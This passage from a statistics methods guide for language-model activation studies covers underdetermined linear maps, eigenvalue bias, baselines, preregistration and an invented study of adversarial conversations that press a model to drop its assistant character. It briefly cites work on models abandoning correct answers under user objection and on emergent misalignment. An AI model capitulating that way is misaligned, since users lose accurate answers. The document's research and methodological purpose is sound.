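For a direction perpendicular to all 190 current activations, the first map gives zero and the second returns the direction unchanged. The second map therefore has at least 3,906 eigenvalues equal to 1. As λ approaches zero, both maps fit the data perfectly, but the first implies that most components of an activation disappear after one turn, while the second implies that they persist indefinitely. Any claim about rank, stability or decay outside the span of the observed activations therefore depends on the choice of penalty.

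Even the remaining eigenvalues can depend on the unobserved part of A. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the only observed transition is from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2). This determines the first column of A but not the second.

| Second column of A | Eigenvalues | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the minimum-norm choice | 0.9 and 0 | Everything decays |
| (0, 1), the choice closest to the identity | 0.9 and 1 | One component persists |
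| (2, 0.9) | 1.53 and 0.27 | One component grows |

All three maps fit the transition exactly. The eigenvalue of 0.9 changes in the last row because the transition leads out of the observed direction, and the next step depends on the unknown column.

Gong (2026), in *Identification and Recovery of Linear Dynamics from Partial Trajectories*, proves that unless the observed states span the whole space, a different map produces exactly the same trajectories, even if the researcher has recorded every coordinate without noise. With ten conversations and d = 4,096, each conversation would need at least 410 transitions to span the space. Even then, the activations may never span it, because activations within a conversation tend to be similar.

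### Why fitted maps tend to show decay

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, used dynamic mode decomposition, a method from fluid mechanics, to fit linear maps to the activations of three fine-tuned models. Each map describes how the activation changes from token to token in a single sentence of 15 to 100 tokens. In an appendix, they examined the eigenvalues for a set of representative sentences and reported that each one produced decaying and stable components.

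Random numbers would give a similar result. If 40 unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions replace a sentence, the minimum-norm map has 39 non-zero eigenvalues, all below 1 in absolute value and typically around 0.92. If the vectors also share a constant component, one eigenvalue is close to 1. The reported pattern is therefore evidence of how the models process text only if it differs from what the same software produces for shuffled or random sequences.

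The paper's accuracy check has the same weakness. Sentences reconstructed from the fitted maps had relative errors of 0.06 to 0.13, which the paper takes as a sign that the linear approximation is quite accurate. But if the fit keeps every component, even a sequence of n random vectors has a relative error of about 1/√n, or 0.26 for 15 tokens and 0.10 for 100, because the reconstruction is exact for all but one of the vectors. The fit to real sentences was probably better than a fit to noise would be, but by much less than the small errors suggest.

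These maps are mainly used to rank the words in a sentence by importance, and the ranking does not depend on the eigenvalues being right. On fake news posts, the top ten words from Llama-3.2-3B included 76% of the words that GPT-4.1 had listed as important, compared with 70% for a ranking based on principal components.

Noise in the inputs also makes components appear to decay faster than they do, even when there are enough samples to determine the map. Suppose a component grows by 2% per step, and noise adds 5% to the variance of the measured inputs. Least squares then estimates a factor of about 1.02/1.05 = 0.97, so the component appears to shrink. Hemati, Rowley and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *De-biasing the dynamic mode decomposition for applied Koopman spectral analysis*, using a simulated system with 250 noisy coordinates and two growing components. The standard method classified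 both components as decaying in all 200 repetitions, even with the data reduced to the correct two dimensions.

Averaging over more runs does not remove this bias. *Variable projection methods for an optimized dynamic mode decomposition* (2017) reports that the error in the standard method's eigenvalues eventually levels off as snapshots are added. *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (2015) found in simulations that the bias can matter less when many coordinates measure the same few components. Hemati's team correct the bias with total least squares, which allows for noise in the inputs as well as the outputs.

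Activation recordings have no sensor noise, but the average activation over a turn reflects that turn's wording as well as any lasting state the researcher cares about. The wording acts like noise, so a decaying eigenvalue may mean only that the next turn uses different words.

### Prediction has to beat "no change"

Held-out prediction is a more realistic goal than recovering the map. In *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco (2026) prove guarantees on the error of one-step prediction from a single dependent sequence, assuming that the influence of the starting point fades quickly enough. Recovering the parameters of the transition rule is not their main aim.

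The comparison needs a suitable baseline because neighbouring turns are often alike. Suppose each coordinate has a turn-to-turn correlation of 0.8 and the same variance at every turn. Predicting no change then has a squared error of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times the variance, so its R² is 0.6. A slightly better rule multiplies the current activation's deviation from the average by 0.8, which gives an R² of 0.64. A fitted map with a held-out R² of 0.55 would be worse than both rules. If the correlation is below 0.5, predicting the average is better than predicting no change, so the researcher should report all three baselines.

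When the minimum-norm map is applied to a new conversation, any part of the activation outside the observed span contributes nothing to the prediction for the next turn. If activations varied equally in all directions, the span of 190 transitions would contain less than 5% of a new activation's squared length. Penalising the map's distance from the identity avoids this problem, because the map then predicts that the unobserved part stays the same.

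The researcher has to hold out whole conversations, as with classifiers. Leaving out each of the ten in turn gives ten comparisons with the baseline. These comparisons are not independent, so listing them all is more informative than a t-test.

### Comparing the repairs

Ridge regression replaces (XXᵀ)⁻¹ in the minimum-norm formula with (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. In the example with two unknowns, a penalty of 5 shrinks the solution from (4, 2) to (2, 1). The penalty changes how much noise the coefficients contain, but it does not make any new quantity estimable because the solution stays in the row space.

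This can matter even when predictions hardly improve. The table uses the favourable example again, with 40 conversations, ten main directions and a rating that depends only on those ten.

| Method | Prediction error | Cosine of the coefficients with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 400 | just over 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Regression on the ten main directions, known in advance | 0.34 | 0.96 |

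The three methods predict almost equally well, but only the last two recover the coefficients. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor way to judge whether the coefficients are accurate. Comparing the coefficients across several penalties with similar errors is a useful check.

As with a classifier, the researcher should choose the penalty on held-out conversations, but with only ten the choice will be noisy. Hastie and colleagues show that leaving out one observation at a time finds the best penalty in large samples of independent observations. They also show that the best penalty approaches zero when the signal lies in a few high-variance directions and d is much larger than N, so a very small chosen penalty is not necessarily a mistake.

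Regressing on a few components, fixed in advance from other data, gives an ordinary least-squares problem with more samples than predictors. With ten components and 40 independent conversations, the fit leaves about 30 residual degrees of freedom, enough for standard errors and tests. The coefficients describe the components rather than the original coordinates, and the method misses any signal outside the components. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly models changes between sentences in a lower-dimensional subspace of the final layer's activations. For maps between turns, the components need to come from other conversations. Hemati's team warn that a subspace estimated from the current or the following states alone may retain some of their noise.

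Sparse methods such as the lasso assume that only a few coefficients are non-zero. In 2009, Martin Wainwright showed that with independent normal inputs, the lasso needs about 2s × log(d − s) observations to find the right s coordinates, provided that their effects are large enough. With 4,096 coordinates, 40 conversations are enough for two non-zero coefficients but not for three. If coordinates are strongly correlated, the lasso may choose the wrong one. Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes, and a direction that is sparse in other axes usually involves nearly every coordinate of an activation vector. Results for normal inputs may also not hold for activations. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that exact fits that minimise the sum of absolute coefficients can behave very differently with normal and non-normal inputs.

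Researchers can also vary activations deliberately instead of relying on those that happen to occur. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) studies how one layer's activation affects the next layer's by varying only the last token's activation and holding the rest of the prompt's activations fixed. Researchers can then choose which directions to explore, so they are no longer limited to the row space of a sample. The resulting map is local, since it describes small changes around one prompt. Extending the method from layers to turns would require generating new text after every change.

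### Which claims the estimates support

The table assumes fewer independent samples than dimensions and no information beyond the sample, except where the last column says otherwise.

| Claim | Status | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The regression or map predicts new conversations better than a stated baseline | Supported | The test must hold out whole conversations, and a map between turns must beat "no change" |
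| A weighted sum of coefficients within the row space has a particular value | Supported, apart from noise | All exact fits agree on it, but a standard error needs a separate estimate of the noise |
| An exact fit will predict well | Supported under assumptions | The signal lies in a few high-variance directions, with many low-variance ones to absorb noise |
| The outcome changes with one of a few components | Supported under assumptions | The components come from other data and are far fewer than the conversations |
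| A few particular coordinates determine the outcome | Supported under assumptions | The true coefficients are sparse and large enough, and the coordinates are not strongly correlated |
| A few components decay or persist from turn to turn | Supported under assumptions | The rest of the activation does not influence them, and the method corrects for noise in the inputs |
| An in-sample R² of 1 shows a real relationship | Unsupported | Random outcomes give the same value |
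| An individual coefficient is large, or differs from zero | Unsupported | Other exact fits give it any value |
| The fitted map is the only one consistent with the data | Unsupported | Infinitely many maps fit equally well |
| The full map has low rank, is stable, or makes most directions decay | Unsupported | The penalty determines its behaviour outside the observed span |

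## A complete plan for one study, and what its report should state

The study below, including its data, is invented. It tests whether adversarial conversations shift a model's activations along a given direction more than matched benign conversations do. It uses 12 pairs of 20-turn conversations and a model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

### The registered plan

Researchers register a study by putting a dated copy of the plan in a public archive before collecting any data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists what to enter for a language-model experiment in each of the eight fields of AsPredicted, a registration website. The invented plan includes similar information and adds what an activation study needs.

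| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 20-turn English conversations about everyday advice, with one model identified by the hash of its weights file. A random draw after registration picks 12 topics from a list of 200 |
| Conditions | In turns 1 to 15, the adversarial user presses the model to drop its usual assistant character, while the benign user discusses the same topic at the same length. The user's messages in turns 16 to 20 are identical |
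| Direction | The mean difference over 150 separate prompt pairs, in which the model either plays a character or answers as itself |
| Layer | Layer 16, chosen using the 150 pairs only |
| Score | The mean projection of the model's last five replies, in units of the standard deviation among 50 ordinary conversations |
| Primary test | Exact two-sided signed-rank test on the 12 pair differences, at the 0.05 level |
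| Sample size | 12 pairs give 80% power for a standardised effect of about 0.9. Pilot differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, so this is a shift of 0.73. The smallest shift that matters is 0.75 |
| Secondary analysis | Sign-flip test on the largest absolute t-statistic over all 32 layers |
| Positive control | The 12 benign conversations, rerun with an instruction to play a character, must score higher than the originals in at least 10 cases |
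| Exclusions | A pair drops out only if recording its activations fails twice. The next topic drawn replaces it |
| Stopping rule | Recording stops at 12 complete pairs, and nobody computes a score before then |
| Pilot history | Eight pairs on topics outside the list, with three versions of the adversarial messages |

The last five user messages are identical because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position along their direction depended most strongly on the latest user message, rather than on its previous position. If the user were still hostile in turn 20, a high score might reflect only that turn's message. With identical messages, the score measures what remains after the pressure stops, but the study cannot measure the shift during the pressure.

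The exclusion rule keeps refusals and garbled replies because the adversarial messages may cause them, and dropping them would remove part of the effect. Jung and colleagues likewise kept short, truncated and degenerate stories in their steering experiment. Excluding conversations for technical faults is safer because the experimental conditions are unlikely to cause those faults. For example, *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) discards a conversation if more than half of its recorded activation values are missing.

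The positive control makes a null result easier to interpret. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They found none strong enough to use, but the same code perfectly separated prompts with an objection from prompts without one, so a bug in the code is unlikely to explain the null result.

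The pilot history matters because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher who tries many versions and registers the one that worked has already made some of the results-driven choices that registration is meant to prevent.

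### What registration can and cannot guarantee

Registration works in most sciences because researchers register their analysis before the data exist. But as Thomas and colleagues point out, anyone can run a released language model before registering. They propose registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on data with no real effect. Of the seven prompt configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next.

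Some of this protection may be due to chance. In one of the two tasks, the true rate was 50% and a "false result" meant a rate of at least 53% on a sample of 100 items. Coin flips would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false results due to chance would disappear on the next model. In the main evaluation, 72.7% of the false results in that task disappeared.

Waiting for a new model is also awkward in an activation study, since the researcher would have to estimate a new direction and choose a new layer. Drawing the topics after registration takes less work and offers similar protection, because the conversations do not yet exist when the researcher commits to the analysis.

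The date the plan was frozen needs independent confirmation. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes registration with a public, independent registry such as the Open Science Framework. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) instead stored its plan in a private repository and published the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Its analysis also stops if any registered script has changed. These are good safeguards against later edits, but the paper acknowledges that nobody outside the project can confirm when the plan was frozen.

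A plan can also include the wording of the study's conclusions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) specified how it would describe each of three possible outcomes before testing 400 neurons. The invented plan does the same for a higher score, a lower score and no detected shift. Each conclusion has to state whether the confidence interval includes a shift of 0.75.

### The result and its wording

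The 12 invented pair differences, adversarial minus benign, are 0.88, −0.27, 1.46, 0.15, 0.61, 2.00, −0.74, 0.39, 1.23, −0.08, 1.05 and 0.52.

The three negative differences have ranks 1, 3 and 7, so the negative rank sum is 11 and the positive one is 67. Of the 4,096 sign combinations, 55 give a negative rank sum of 11 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 110/4,096 = 0.027.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the shift, from the 78 averages of pairs of differences, is 0.60. Leaving out the 13 lowest and 13 highest averages gives a 95.8% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.14.

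In the secondary analysis, the largest t-statistic is at layer 19, and 7% of sign flips give a maximum at least as large. All 12 positive controls score higher than the originals. The report could then conclude:

> In 12 matched pairs of conversations with one model, replies that followed adversarial messages scored higher on the role-play direction at layer 16 than replies that followed benign ones. The estimated shift was 0.60 (95.8% interval 0.07 to 1.14; exact two-sided signed-rank test, p = 0.027), and nine of the 12 differences were positive. The interval includes shifts too small to matter as well as shifts above 0.75. A search over all 32 layers did not reach significance (p = 0.07).

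The study measured activations, not behaviour, so this conclusion does not imply that the model abandoned its assistant character. Nor does it imply that layer 16 is special or that other models would respond the same way. "Adversarial" here means the kind of pressure in these scripts, so a conclusion about jailbreaks or threats would need other conversations.

The standardised effect in the sample is 0.77. Significant estimates from small studies tend to be too high, so anyone planning a replication should assume a smaller effect.

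Now suppose that every difference had been 0.45 lower. The smaller rank sum would be 30 and the p-value 0.52, and the report could conclude:

> The test did not detect a shift along the role-play direction at layer 16 (estimate 0.15, 95.8% interval −0.38 to 0.69; exact two-sided signed-rank test, p = 0.52). The interval excludes an average shift of 0.75, the smallest defined as important in the plan, but includes smaller shifts in either direction. The positive control succeeded in all 12 conversations.

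It would be wrong to report that adversarial messages had no effect, since the interval includes a shift of 0.6. Aamir and Bin Adil are similarly careful with their own null result. They report finding no single linear direction of usable strength in two small models, at one token position and with their sample sizes. They had defined "usable" in advance as an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.70, and their best cross-validated values were 0.58 and 0.55. With shuffled labels, the area had a standard deviation of 0.035 in one model and 0.047 in the other, so a true value of 0.70 looks unlikely in both. This makes their null result more informative than a large p-value alone would be.

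### The same data analysed by turn

A less careful researcher might compare the 240 turns in each condition turn by turn, which gives 240 differences. To make the example reproducible, suppose that the differences in each block of five turns equal the pair's score plus −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each pair then has the same average over the last five turns as over all 20.

The signed-rank test on 240 differences uses a normal approximation, which *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives in its appendix. Under the null hypothesis, the rank sum has a mean of 14,460 and a standard deviation of 1,077. The negative ranks sum to 6,146, which is 7.7 standard deviations below the mean.

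| | 12 pairs | 240 turns treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated shift | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% interval | 0.07 to 1.14 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| p-value | 0.027 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Conclusion | There is evidence of a positive shift, which may or may not be large enough to matter | The shift is beyond doubt, and it is too small to matter |
| p-value if every difference were 0.45 lower | 0.52 | 0.036 |
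| Conclusion in that case | No shift detected | There is a small but significant positive shift |

The error matters even though both analyses of the original data reject the null hypothesis. The interval from 240 turns excludes 0.75, so the researcher would wrongly rule out an important shift. With the lower differences, only the pooled analysis rejects the null hypothesis.

The intraclass correlation in these data is about 0.52. With 20 turns per pair, a test that treats the turns as independent would reject a true null hypothesis more than half the time. Schessl's checklist for turn-level studies recommends labelling pooled tests as exploratory, which is honest but does not make a p-value of 0.036 more accurate.

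### What the report should state

Biomedical journals have used reporting checklists for years, and many of their items also apply to activation studies. The following six matter most for a study with few conversations.

1. State the number of units at every level. Here there are 12 pairs, 24 conversations and 480 turns, plus the 150 pairs used for the direction. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell whether N is 12 or 240. EQUATOR Network's *The ARRIVE reporting checklist*, written for animal research, requires authors to say whether the experimental unit is an animal, a litter or a cage. Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* requires them to say whether they measured distinct samples or the same sample repeatedly. *Encoded Early, Used Late* reports 56 "speaker instances" after pooling both speakers in each conversation, which suggests 28 conversations. The reason for the sample size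 belongs here too.

2. Explain how the direction and the layer were chosen, and on which data. This is the only way for readers to rule out double use of data. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied where models produce wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the criteria for success, and reserved 2,253 new cases for the main tests. They report that 23 of 29 registered checks passed, and they describe the failures. Several of their charts combine both sets of cases, so the separate results for the new cases are the ones to rely on.

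3. Name the exact test and say whether it was one-sided or two-sided. "Wilcoxon test" could mean the signed-rank or the rank-sum test, and either could use an exact count or a normal approximation. For a signed-rank test, the report should also give the number of non-zero differences. When a p-value is the lowest that the number of permutations allows, the report should say so, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does.

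4. Give the number of comparisons, including those that did not work. A p-value of 0.027 means something different if it was the best of 32. In one of the models that Aamir and Bin Adil studied, the best of 28 layers scored 0.582, just above a threshold of 0.574 from shuffled labels. But the shuffled runs averaged 0.504, so the threshold probably applies to a single layer and not to the best of 28. The layer's narrow success is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a useful table that marks each analysis as registered, exploratory, part of a pilot, or added later with a decision rule written before the result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, which prevents a failed measurement from counting as a success.

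5. Report the estimate with its interval, in units that readers can interpret. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) compared how often people judged human-written and model-written poems to be human. The estimated difference was zero, with an interval from −17 to 17 percentage points, which tells readers far more than "not significant". Counts are also valuable because readers can calculate an interval from them. In one model, Agarwal and colleagues reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new calculus problems. If those cases are independent, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 66% to 99.8%.

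6. Publish the code, the settings and the score for every unit. The 12 differences fit on one line, and they let anyone repeat the test or try a different one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For an activation study, the settings include the exact prompts, the token positions and the direction itself, which is a file of 4,096 numbers.

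The report should also list every departure from the registered plan. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) lists five, including replacing the registered trend test with one suited to repeated measurements. That change was probably an improvement, but readers can judge it only because the paper names both tests. In the invented study, if the researchers had to replace one topic after two failed recordings, the report would name the topic and the condition that failed.
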